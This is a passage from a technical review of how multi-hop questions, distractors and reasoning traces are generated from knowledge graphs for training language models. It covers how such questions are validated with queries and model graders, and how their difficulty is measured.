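The steps were also small. Chen and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Their learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, was 0.00001. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the best LoRA rate for Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters was about 0.001, which is 100 times higher. Even the lowest LoRA rate they tried was three times the one used on the contracts. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that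 LoRA needs a rate about ten times as high as training all the weights does. A rate of 0.00001 would be more usual for training all the weights. The best rate for the contract data could be different, but a low rate and only 281 steps would explain why both students hardly changed.

Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether new examples are better than repeated ones. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on long reasoning traces, keeping the number of training steps fixed. The model averaged 39% on three mathematics and science benchmarks when trained on 1,600 examples repeated 32 times, compared with 17% when trained on 51,200 examples seen once. Repetition did better partly because the model had learned to finish its answers. It finished 89% of them after 32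 repetitions and 24% after a single pass.

O'Neill and colleagues found that training on 10,000 examples made the model better at predicting held-out text than the same amount of training with repeated passes over 5,000. This was true in all 12 comparisons, with an average reduction in error of 16%. They measured prediction error rather than benchmark scores, and their data came from business tasks in areas such as leasing and security, which are probably closer to contract questions than long mathematical solutions are. The result somewhat supports the view that volume mattered in the contract study, but it doesn't show how much of the 16-point difference between 20,000 and 80,000 examples came from volume and how much from extra steps.

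A fairer test would train one student on 18,000 random chains and another on 18,000 constrained chains, each for 1,250 steps, or about 4.4 passes through the data. It would also tune the learning rate and repeat each run several times, since Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once. If both students scored close to 38%, the number of steps would explain most of the original gain. If both stayed near 22%, the case that the gain came from data volume would be much stronger. A clear gap between them would mean that the choice of path matters.

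Even a tie in that test would be weak evidence about random paths in general. The 18,000 random examples were the 22.0% that the teacher managed to write up, and the chains behind them may well have been the most coherent ones. If so, the test compared constrained chains with the best of the random ones, after the checks had removed most of the difference that the constraints were meant to make.

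## Turning a path into a question, an answer and a worked solution

A path is a list of triples, which has to be turned into a question a person might ask. The easiest way is to use templates, which are sentences with gaps. A template for the relation "acquired" could be "Which company did ___ acquire?", and a program fills the gap with a name from the graph. Ho and colleagues wrote the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA this way, and PhantomWiki, a generator of fictional worlds, also writes questions by rule. In *DrKGC* (2025), a language model writes a template for each relation, and ordinary code fills it in.

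Templates keep to the facts in the graph and cost almost nothing per question, but the questions sound alike, and a student model can learn the phrasing instead of the reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues argue that 2WikiMultihopQA is easy for large language models because it was built from a small set of hand-written rules. As a compromise, people can write the templates and a model can paraphrase them, which *CorpusQA* (2026) does to avoid overfitting to set phrasings.

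A teacher model writes more varied questions, but they can skip a hop, name a middle entity or lack support in the path. *CGMIS* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave its teacher four rules. The question may use only the starting node and the text attached to the links, and it may not name any middle or final node. The answer must depend on the whole path, and finding it must take inference, not just looking up a fact. A program can search the question for forbidden names, but it can't as easily check whether the answer depends on every hop.

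The teacher can work from the triples alone or from the triples and their source passages. The pipeline in *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs* (2026) supplies only one or two facts about the answer. This keeps the prompt short, but the teacher can't restore a condition that was lost in extraction, such as the date until which Lumen Labs was based in Orlec. The pipeline in *Question-Answer Extraction from Scientific Articles Using Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2025) adds the paragraphs around the main entities, and its answers scored highly for relevance and factuality. But passages make each call more expensive, and the teacher may add other facts from them to the question, some of which could create a shortcut to the answer.

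### Joining single-hop questions

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from existing single-hop questions. Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a named entity that occurs in the second. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, whose name occurs in "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Replacing his name with the description in the first question gives "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

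The same substitution works on a path through the invented graph, starting from the last hop:

1. What does Vireo make?
2. What does the company that Lumen Labs acquired make?
3. What does the company that Ada Novak's company acquired make?

The method fails if the shared name refers to two different things. Trivedi and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if an entity tagger gave both mentions the same type, and a Wikipedia search and an entity-linking model each returned the same result for both. Crowd workers later rejected only 8% of the pairs that passed. To prevent repetition, they used each linking entity in at most 25 multi-hop questions. They also removed the linking name from the second question and discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer that question.

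Finally, 17 selected workers wrote the finished wording for 25 to 60 cents a question, about $11,000 in total. A teacher model now usually does this step.

### Hiding the path

The same three facts can produce questions that demand very different amounts of work:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Plain | Ada Novak founded Lumen Labs, which acquired Vireo. What does Vireo make? |
| Middle entities hidden | What does the firm that Ada Novak's company acquired make? |
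| Relations compressed | Which product did Ada Novak gain through a takeover? |
| Names obfuscated | A graduate of Tarn University founded a company that later bought another firm. What does that firm make? |

The plain version of the question takes one hop to answer, because the wording supplies the other two. Hiding the names Lumen Labs and Vireo forces the solver to find them, but the question still lists the relations to follow. In *HiddenPathQA*, Jo and Choi (2026) object to this kind of leak. They cite a question from an older dataset that asks who directed the films written by the screenwriter of *To Catch a Thief*, which states almost the whole path.

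One remedy is to combine several relations into one. According to *ConRAG* (2026), some 2WikiMultihopQA questions were made this way using 28 logical rules, so that a father's father becomes a paternal grandfather. Jo and Choi went further and used GPT-5-mini to look for everyday phrases, such as "family history" for a chain that runs through a father and a grandfather to the grandfather's disease. They reviewed 7,615 of the resulting questions by hand and kept 1,055, or 14%.

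Compression can also change what a question means, and such a review may not catch the change. One question they kept asks for which condition the drug irbesartan has an established clinical benefit. Its path links the drug to a protein, the protein to a gene and the gene to high blood pressure. The answer is correct, but the path doesn't establish it, since a drug can act on a protein connected with a disease without treating the disease.

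If a question contains real names, a model may also be able to answer it from memory, without following the path. Jo and Choi replaced the names in their five-option questions with codes such as E_0321. This lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy without access to the graph from 66.6% to 25.7%, about what it would have scored by always choosing option b. Codes don't work in questions for search agents, which need something to search for, so pipelines for agents use vague descriptions instead.

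Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, built their training data for web-search agents around such descriptions. They start from a rare entity in Wikidata, collect web pages about it and grow a graph of related entities. They then sample a part of the graph, write a question about it and make its details less specific. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name becomes an initial, and a market share becomes "less than 1%". With browsing tools, o4-mini answered 47.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 90.2% in an earlier training set for web agents.

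Lu and colleagues also blur facts along the path for DeepDive. They use an attribute of the final node as the answer, instead of the node itself. On the invented graph, the answer might be the year Vireo began trading, which is harder to guess than a well-known name.

### When obfuscation allows a second answer

Suppose Tarn University has another graduate, Ivo Brandt, whose company bought a maker of lenses. The obfuscated question in the table now has two correct answers, "detectors" and "lenses", but RL would give no reward for "lenses". Adding that the founder's company was in the same city as the university would rule Brandt out if his company was elsewhere. A program can search the graph for other correct answers, but it will find this one only if the graph includes Brandt.

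Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions have no unique answer, which they say is partly why models score low on them. They also say that the stated answer always satisfies the conditions in the question, but one of their two printed examples suggests otherwise. It asks for a musical piece closely associated with a South American capital and gives the answer as "the Rue de Rivoli", the name of a street in Paris.

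### Open answers, multiple choice and distractors

With open-ended answers, the checker has to recognise different names for the same thing. Multiple choice reduces the check to comparing letters, but it rewards guessing. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions is right about a quarter of the time, and RL reinforces whatever reasoning came before each lucky guess.

Weak distractors make this worse. If the options for the Ada Novak question are detectors, Orlec, Vesna and Tarn University, only detectors are a product, so the solver can choose the answer without knowing any facts. Distractors should at least be of the same type as the answer, such as lenses or batteries. The best ones match a likely mistake. If Lumen Labs itself makes lasers, a solver who stops one hop early will choose "lasers".

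A graph is a good source of plausible wrong options, or distractors, for multiple-choice questions. Jo and Choi choose entities of the same type as the answer from the intended path or neighbouring paths. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) gives a model plausible but incorrect paths and asks it to write distractors from them. Without such guidance, a model's distractors may be less varied. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models' distractors resembled one another but not those written by people.

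In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how distractors affect RL. They defined a distractor's strength as the share of a model's wrong answers in which the model picks that distractor. They then trained models on ten-option questions cut to two options, the correct answer and one distractor, and tested them on ten-option questions.

| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
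|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |

The strongest distractor was less than one point better than a random one, while the weakest was three to seven points worse. Avoiding very weak distractors therefore matters much more than finding the best ones.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether removing the answer options works better. They trained Llama and Qwen on medical exam questions and averaged each model's scores on five medical tests. Llama averaged 50.46% and Qwen 40.83% after training with open answers, compared with 51.90% and 42.62% after training with multiple choice and distractors that a model had improved over seven rounds. However, four of the five tests were multiple choice, which favours models trained in that format. On the fifth, which required short answers, Llama did slightly better after training with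 open answers.

The model can also propose a distractor that is actually correct. It did so in 222 of 5,000 questions, for example by offering thiamine when the answer was vitamin B1. This is easy to catch if the graph stores both names on one node. It is harder to catch when the fact that makes the distractor correct is missing from the graph, for instance if Vireo also makes lenses.

### Worked solutions from a teacher that knows the answer

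For SFT, the teacher also has to write a reasoning trace. Showing it the path should keep it from inventing facts, but the path ends in the answer, so the teacher may reason backwards from it. In a test reported in *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), a teacher given a wrong answer in its prompt produced a matching answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 points more than chance would explain.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured a subtler form of this dependence. At each point in a trace, they compared how uncertain the model was about the next word with and without the answer in view:

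dependence = average of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

A high value means that the answer guided the teacher's writing, and the student will not have that guide. Having the teacher first outline abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then expand the outline worked better than telling it not to reveal the answer until the end. That instruction reduced the overlap in wording between trace and answer but increased the trace's dependence on the answer, perhaps because the model had to keep track of what to avoid. Students trained on a refined version of the outline method scored up to 10 points higher than students trained on traces that hid the answer.

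Those experiments used general questions without graph paths. A correct path gives the teacher model real intermediate steps as well as the answer, so the teacher may invent less. But if the path is irrelevant, the teacher may also write a solution that justifies using it.

### The fs1 study

In *Follow the Path*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) directly tested path-grounded traces, which they call fs1. They took 3,519 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset of multi-hop questions that were generated automatically from a knowledge graph and then paraphrased by people. Two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, produced ordinary traces by answering each question from the question alone. For the grounded traces, the researchers looked up the shortest Wikidata paths from the entities in the question to the answer and added them to the prompt as "inspiration".

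They kept only traces with correct final answers, which left 3,434 ordinary and 3,886 grounded ones. Before this filter, a judge model accepted 49% of the ordinary answers and 65% of the grounded ones. Because the paths contained the answers, the increase is weak evidence of better reasoning, and the filter is a weaker check on the grounded traces.

The researchers trained eight models, with 360 million to 32 billion parameters, on each training set and tested them closed-book on six test sets with 23,900 questions in total. In their headline result, the grounded 32-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 14 percentage points higher than the untuned one. This result counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct, so a user would still need a way to pick out the correct attempt.

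The gains are much smaller with a single attempt. The table gives each model's average over the six tests, weighted equally. "Prompted" means the researchers asked the untuned model to think step by step.

| Model | Untuned | Prompted | Ordinary traces | Grounded traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.8% | 14.8% | 15.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.0% |
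| SmolLM2-1.7B | 22.9% | 23.5% | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 28.8% | 31.8% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9% | 36.3% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.0% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.8% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| Average | 26.8% | 28.0% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

Training on grounded traces raised scores by 1.2 points over the untuned models, but training on ordinary traces raised them by 2.0, and using the prompt alone, with no training, did as well as training on grounded traces. Across the 48 combinations of model and test, grounded traces beat the untuned model in 33 but beat ordinary traces in only 15. Five of those 15 were on the ComplexWebQuestions test, which comes from the same dataset as the training questions. The single-attempt results therefore give no sign that adding the paths helped in general.

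Zhang and colleagues infer that the paths caused the improvement because the 32-billion-parameter model did equally well on ComplexWebQuestions whichever teacher wrote its grounded traces. But both sets of traces had paths, so this comparison can't isolate their effect. As further evidence for the paths, they report that grounded traces helped most on questions needing three or more hops. That result again allows the model 16 attempts per question, and they assumed that any question without recorded relations needed more than three hops.

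The quality of the paths may be part of the problem. One question asks for the geographic region of the country that used the Ottoman lira. The path supplied with it runs from Istanbul, the birthplace of Konstantin Bazili, through the relation "work location" to the Near East. The teacher's trace goes back and forth between possible answers, then settles on the Near East because "the clues" point there. A student trained on this learns to rely on clues that it will not have. In most pipelines, the teacher writes the question from the path, so the path is more likely to be relevant. Grounded traces might work better there, but the fs1 experiment didn't test this because it looked up its paths only after the questions existed.

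## Checking that a generated question is valid

Faulty questions are common even in widely used datasets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked over 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand and found that 57% of the answers were correct on average. In a sample of 300 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, the source of the fs1 training questions, 49.3% of the answers were correct. The fs1 researchers kept only traces whose answers matched the dataset's, so when the dataset's answer was wrong, they kept the traces that repeated the error.

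### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Question from the invented graph | Stated answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | What does the firm that Ada Novak's company acquired make? | Vireo | Vireo is the firm, not the product |
| Several right answers | Which organisation is in Orlec? | Lumen Labs | Tarn University is there too |
| Answer visible in the question | In which city is Lumen Labs, the Orlec company that bought Vireo? | Orlec | The solver only has to copy a word |
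| Unsupported step | In which city is Vireo? | Orlec | The path gives only the location of Vireo's owner |
| Awkward or pointless question | Which thing does a thing acquired by a thing founded by Ada Novak make? | Detectors | The answer is right, but nobody would ask this |

Zhang and colleagues found cases of most of these problems. One question asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and the dataset gives the answer as "2005". Another asks which American actress is known for a film she starred in, and the only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan. A third asks for an American university alumnus with the same nationality as the creator of Kryptos, a sculpture by an American, so any American alumnus would be correct.

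### What programs can check

Checks written in ordinary code take the least compute. They can confirm that a question has four options with one marked correct, and that neither the answer nor any middle node appears in the wording. If the teacher has to quote a sentence in support of each fact, code can also check that the quotation occurs in the source passage. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the fact. Text matching also finds only exact wording. If Orlec is Vesna's only port, a search for "Orlec" would miss a question that calls Lumen Labs "the company in Vesna's only port".

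A graph query finds every node that fits a pattern. For the question about organisations in Orlec, the pattern is any node with a "based in" or "located in" link to Orlec. The query returns both Lumen Labs and Tarn University, so the program can reject the question or ask the teacher for another clue. The query also detects a wrong answer, because that answer will be missing from the results.

Zhang and colleagues built their generator, KGQAGen, around this check. The teacher writes a question, its answers and a query in SPARQL, a standard language for querying graphs. A program then runs the query on Wikidata and accepts the question if the results match the teacher's answers. Of the 10,787 resulting questions, 300 were checked by hand, and 96% of those were accurate.

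However, a query tests only the formal version of a question. Suppose the teacher writes "Which company did Vireo acquire?" but the query looks up the company that acquired Vireo. The query returns Lumen Labs, as expected, and the question passes with a false answer. For this reason, in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025), two people rated each sampled question for how well it matched its query, as well as for fluency and ambiguity.

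An answer that is correct in the graph may still lack support in the documents that a model will read. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) examined InfoSeek, a set of questions about images, with answers taken from Wikidata. A model checked the answers against the Wikipedia pages used for testing and found no support for about 22% of them.

### A pipeline built around graph queries

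*Clearing the FoG*, by Sun and colleagues, builds questions backwards from the answer and checks them mainly with queries. About a third of its starting entities led to a finished question.

| Stage | Candidates | Kept | Rejected | Teacher calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and verify a one-hop question | 20,000 | 14,400 | 28% | 20,000 |
| Replace names with descriptions | 14,400 | 8,784 | 39% | 86,400 |
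| Write the final question and filter | 8,784 | 6,588 | 25% | 8,784 |

Replacing names took three quarters of the roughly 17.5 calls per finished question. To replace a name, the teacher looks up the facts around it, chooses some, writes a description and verifies it. If the description fails, the teacher tries again.

Sun and colleagues prove that replacing a name in a question with a description that fits it can't remove the original answer. But the proof doesn't rule out new answers, and the final filter limits the number of answers while still allowing more than one.

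The filter also checks for clues that the solver doesn't need. To save time, it considers only the shortest route from each named entity to the answer, which takes 5.1 queries per question, compared with 48.6 for checking every combination of routes. In an audit of 200 candidates, this faster version missed a shortcut in 1.5% of them. It can find only shortcuts within the graph. Detecting answers that a model has already memorized requires the tests in the next section.

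To test whether the questions were useful for training, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to search Wikidata. The model learned from a teacher's searches on 6,588 questions, which were generated, taken from the benchmarks' training sets, or a mixture of the two. The scores are the share of test questions the model answered correctly.

| Training questions | WikiWebQuestions | QALD10-en | GTSQA |
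|---|---|---|---|
| From the benchmarks | 64.5% | 37.9% | 41.5% |
| Generated | 68.2% | 40.4% | 44.6% |
| Mixed | 70.1% | 42.3% | 46.2% |

Training on the generated questions gave scores 2.5 to 3.7 points higher than training on the benchmarks' own questions. This is unlikely to be chance, because repeated runs of the mixed model varied by only about 0.3 points on the two benchmarks with such figures. The gain is good evidence that the generated questions were useful, especially since people wrote the questions in WikiWebQuestions and QALD10-en. But all the generated questions had passed the filters, so the experiment can't show how much the filters contributed.

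Each generated question also comes with its supporting triples, which Sun and colleagues used in RL. They rewarded the model for correct answers, valid searches, and the share of these triples it retrieved. Each triple counted only once, so repeated searches earned nothing extra. On WikiWebQuestions, the mixed model's score rose from 70.1% to 74.4% after RL without the evidence reward and to 76.9% with it. On GTSQA, it rose from 46.2% to 47.0% without the evidence reward and to 50.5% with it. Rewarding retrieval of the known triples worked better than rewarding the model based on a model's rating of the reasoning, which gave 75.4% on WikiWebQuestions and 48.3% on GTSQA.

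The final model scored 2.8 to 3.9 points higher on the three benchmarks than KG-R1, an earlier RL method that the researchers retrained on the same model and data. It also scored 77.2% on WebQSP, which uses Freebase, an older graph that the model wasn't trained on. The absolute score is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues judged only 52 of 100 sampled WebQSP answers correct.

### Using models as graders

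Queries can't show whether a question is awkward, and they can't be used when the source is ordinary text, so most pipelines have a model grade each candidate. Suppose 80% of 10,000 candidates are valid, and a grader accepts 95% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones. It would accept 7,600 valid questions and 600 invalid ones, so about 7% of the accepted questions would be invalid. If there are two graders, both must accept a question.

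| Graders | Valid kept | Invalid kept | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| One | 7,600 | 600 | 92.7% |
| Two with independent errors | 7,220 | 180 | 97.6% |
| Two with identical errors | 7,600 | 600 | 92.7% |

A second grader is valuable if it makes different mistakes and useless if it makes the same ones. Real graders fall in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent graders:

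effective graders = number of graders ÷ (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation)

With an error correlation of 0.39, nine graders are equivalent to about 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent graders. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. If the errors of the two graders in the example had the same correlation among both valid and invalid questions, about 95.5% of the surviving questions would be valid.

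Using different models as graders makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. But the paper's ten graders were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

### How closely graders agree with people

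Some graders are much worse than the one in the example. In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn single-hop questions about Indonesian culture into two-hop ones. People checked 3,000 of these and found about 65% acceptable. Model graders accepted 82% of the questions that people found acceptable, but 22% of the questions the graders accepted were bad. If 65% of the questions used to compare the graders with people were also acceptable, the graders accepted about 43% of the bad ones, and filtering raised the acceptable share only from 65% to 78%.

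The rate of serious faults depended heavily on the type of question. Reviewers found serious faults in 68% of questions based on comparisons, such as a province's rank by area of rice fields. Permadi and colleagues often traced these faults to false claims about rankings, which a query could check if the graph contained the figures.

Graders do better on narrower tasks. For one of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues asked a model whether a path supported every condition in a question. When the question was who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1999, the model rejected a path because it linked people to the office but not to the year. In a sample of 100 accepted and 100 rejected paths, human judgments agreed with the model's 93% of the time.

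Other results are harder to interpret. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model agreed with two people almost as closely as the two people agreed with each other, but on only 20 tasks. In *DocHop-QA* (2025), one set of GPT-4o's ratings of 50 questions had a correlation of only 0.354 with people's ratings. Agreement can look poor when nearly every question gets a high score, because small differences in scores then have a large effect on the correlation. Scores were clustered this way on at least one of that study's criteria.

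People therefore need to check a sample of the questions, but these checks have limits too. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) reports that about 91% of answers were correct in samples of 90 questions, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Annotators can also disagree with each other. In the Indonesian study, agreement between two annotators was 0.75 for questions with geographical clues but only 0.35 for those that combined two conditions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

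### A scoring rubric

*Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed rubric for questions generated from Wikipedia. Two models first discard any question whose answer appears in its wording, can't be verified objectively or is definitely wrong. They then score the rest out of 12.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Educational value | 0–4 |
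| Concerns specific people, places or events | 0–2 |
| The question is clear and coherent | 0–2 |
| The answer follows from the question | 0–2 |
| The listed facts are relevant and form a complete chain | 0–2 |

A question is kept if its average score is at least 8 and it has no zeros. In the scored examples included in the instructions, a question that adds a number of people to a number of floors to get a year receives zero for coherence, and one that asks when the statue "Amazone" was completed receives three of the four points for educational value.

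The rubric is lenient about logic because it adds up the points from each criterion. A question whose answer has "logical gaps" gets one point out of two for that criterion and can still total 11. The graders may also answer "unknown" when asked whether an answer is correct, and the question still goes on to scoring. They see the list of facts behind the question but not the source documents, so a false answer about an obscure subject could easily pass.

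In one run, the filter rejected 834,624 of 2,161,357 candidates (39%) for faults in the question, answer or supporting facts. Yet training without the filter lowered the average score on six factual tests only slightly, from 22.8% to 21.7%. Many of the rejected questions may have been just trivial or vague, or the graders may have rejected good ones. It is hard to tell because Li and colleagues don't compare the graders' scores with human ratings. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that simple correctness checks can matter as much as a larger dataset.

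### A medical answer that is not on its path

Dedhia and colleagues used two model graders on their medical questions and kept a question only if both approved it. The path for one printed question from their test set runs from pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, a rare lung disease, to pulmonary hypertension, and then through "treated by" to nitric oxide. The question describes a patient with both conditions and asks for the best treatment. Nitric oxide is not among the options, which are inhaled corticosteroids, sildenafil, N-acetylcysteine and bronchodilators. The marked answer is sildenafil.

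Sildenafil also treats pulmonary hypertension, so the answer may be medically reasonable. But the path doesn't include sildenafil, so the answer came from the teacher model's own knowledge. The question therefore loses the main advantage of using a graph, which is that the answer is fixed in advance. The path supplied the topic and the link between the two diseases, but an error in the teacher's knowledge of drugs would have ended up in the answer key.

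The graders may have approved it partly because their instructions require a single yes or no on whether the question and answer are logical, medically accurate and faithful to the source. A grader may therefore approve a plausible answer without noticing that it is missing from the path. One of the graders, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also wrote the questions.

A training example has a different problem, which is that two of its options fit Turner syndrome. The marked answer is correct, since the path ends at cubitus valgus, an increased carrying angle of the elbows that is a sign of the syndrome. But another option, a webbed neck and short stature, also fits. The teacher's reasoning trace includes this overlap and selects the elbows because they are affected more often, but those frequencies are not on the path either.

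Comparing each marked answer with the last node on its path would have flagged the sildenafil question with very little effort. It would also have flagged the elbow question, whose answer just describes cubitus valgus in plain words, so a person or a model would have to review the mismatches. Running this comparison on all 24,000 training questions could show how common such mismatches are, which a few printed examples can't.

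## Measuring how hard a question is

A valid question is useless for RL if the student always solves it or never does. Designed difficulty is an estimate based on how the question was built: its number of hops, the shape of its path and the vagueness of its descriptions. Found difficulty is measured by having solvers try the question, usually as their pass rate. Designed difficulty takes little compute to estimate, but it is often wrong.

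### How a shortcut changes the difficulty

The question about the country of Ada Novak's company has an intended path of three hops and a shortcut through her university. If a model recalls each fact on the path in 60% of its attempts, it will complete the path only about 22% of the time (0.6³). But if it recalls the university's country in 90% of its attempts and guesses that the company is in the same country, its pass rate will be at least 90%. RL would then reinforce this guess, which fails for every founder who moved abroad.

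Even without shortcuts, the number of hops is a poor guide to how hard a question is. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) argues that extra hops mostly compound the errors made at each step, just as errors in triples compound along a path. If a solver gets each clear hop right 98% of the time, it gets five in a row right about 90% of the time, so those five hops are no harder than one ambiguous hop that it gets right 90% of the time.

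Questions that a designer would expect to be harder can turn out to be easier. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), accuracy was 75.7% on questions that combined pages from different documents and 61.2% on those that combined pages from the same one. Within a single document, accuracy depended little on how many pages separated the two pieces of evidence and more on how similar they were in meaning. It fell from 72.4% for the most similar evidence to 34.8% for dissimilar evidence.

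### Multi-hop questions that need only one hop

Researchers first measured the problem on HotpotQA, where each question comes with two useful paragraphs and eight distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each paragraph separately and so couldn't combine facts from two of them. Its F1 score was 67, while the best system they compared it with scored 70. On 200 questions whose two useful paragraphs were linked by a shared entity, people's scores also fell only slightly, from 87 with all ten paragraphs to 82 with one of the useful two missing.

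Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these linked questions by hand:

| What the question needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several hops | 27% | The city of the university where a named psychologist taught |
| One hop, because the distractors are weak | 35% | The government post of an actress, when only one actress in the text held one |
| One hop, because some clues are unnecessary | 26% | The founder of a company, with two further descriptions of him |
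| One hop by design | 8% | The release date of an album |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. The 35% with weak distractors show that difficulty depends on the documents as well as the question. Wikipedia as a whole includes many actresses who have held government posts. When the search covered all of Wikipedia, the single-paragraph model's F1 fell to 38, partly because retrieval missed the right paragraphs. Choosing harder distractors lowered its score from 67 to 47, but retraining on similar distractors brought it back up to 60.

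Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found shortcuts in 26 of 50 linked questions. One question asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by a football statistics body in 1992. Answering it is meant to require first identifying the father, Peter Schmeichel, but only one sentence in the text mentions such a vote, so a model can find the answer by matching a few words. They added paragraphs with false answers that fit the shortcut but not the whole question, such as "World's Best Defender" instead of "World's Best Goalkeeper". With these paragraphs added, a standard model's exact-match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. Training on altered examples raised it to 37.7%.

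These tests show that shortcuts exist, but not how much of a model's score depends on them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) estimates this by removing the two supporting facts from the text one at a time and recording the model's answer each time. If the more confident of the two answers is right, the model could have answered without connecting the facts. XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, and this "disconnected reasoning" could account for all but 17.5 points. Combining facts may contribute more than that, since a model that can answer without a fact may still use it when it is there.

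### Shortcuts for search agents

Search agents are much more capable than those models, but their training questions have similar faults. A question for an agent usually contains several clues, and the agent needs only enough of them to identify the answer. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, express this as a lower bound:

searches needed ≥ the minimum, over all sufficient sets of clues, of max(E, D)

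E is the number of searches needed to collect evidence for a set of clues, and D is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each depends on an earlier result. The bound assumes that the solver uses no prior knowledge, but an agent may guess the answer from memory and search only to confirm it. A question with ten clues may also take only one search if one clue identifies the answer, if a single page covers several clues, or if the question contains a name or date that lets the agent skip earlier searches.

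Deng and colleagues had the same agent attempt 200 questions from each of several public datasets. On one, OpenSeeker, successful runs averaged about 50 searches, but the answer first appeared in round 2.5 on average (a round can include several searches). Most of the searching came after that, so the number of searches alone overstates how hard the answer was to find.

Deng and colleagues' generator starts from obscure entities, spreads the evidence over several sources and replaces exact values with vaguer ones. A strong agent then tries each draft question, and the generator revises those that are too easy. As Deng and colleagues removed these controls one after another, the agent's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0% and its average number of searches fell from 92 to 31. SearchArt, another generator, also uses obscure entities and scattered evidence.

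The controls also seem to improve training. Deng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 3,000 runs from their questions and another on 3,000 runs from the public datasets, with both sets averaging 100 searches per run. The first copy scored 63.9% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and the second scored 60.7%. Training on public data that averaged 30 searches per run gave 55.7%. Longer searches helped, but they explain only part of the gap between 55.7% and 63.9%.

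### Pass rates and their noise

A pass rate includes the effect of any shortcuts the solver finds, but it is only an estimate. If a model's true success rate on a question is p and it makes n independent attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Attempts | Standard error at a true rate of 50% | Standard error at a true rate of 10% | Chance of no successes at a true rate of 10% |
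|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.4 points | 13.4 points | 59% |
| 8 | 17.7 points | 10.6 points | 43% |
| 16 | 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 19% |
| 64 | 6.3 points | 3.8 points | 0.1% |

If the model solves a question half the time, its measured solve rate over 16 attempts will often be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

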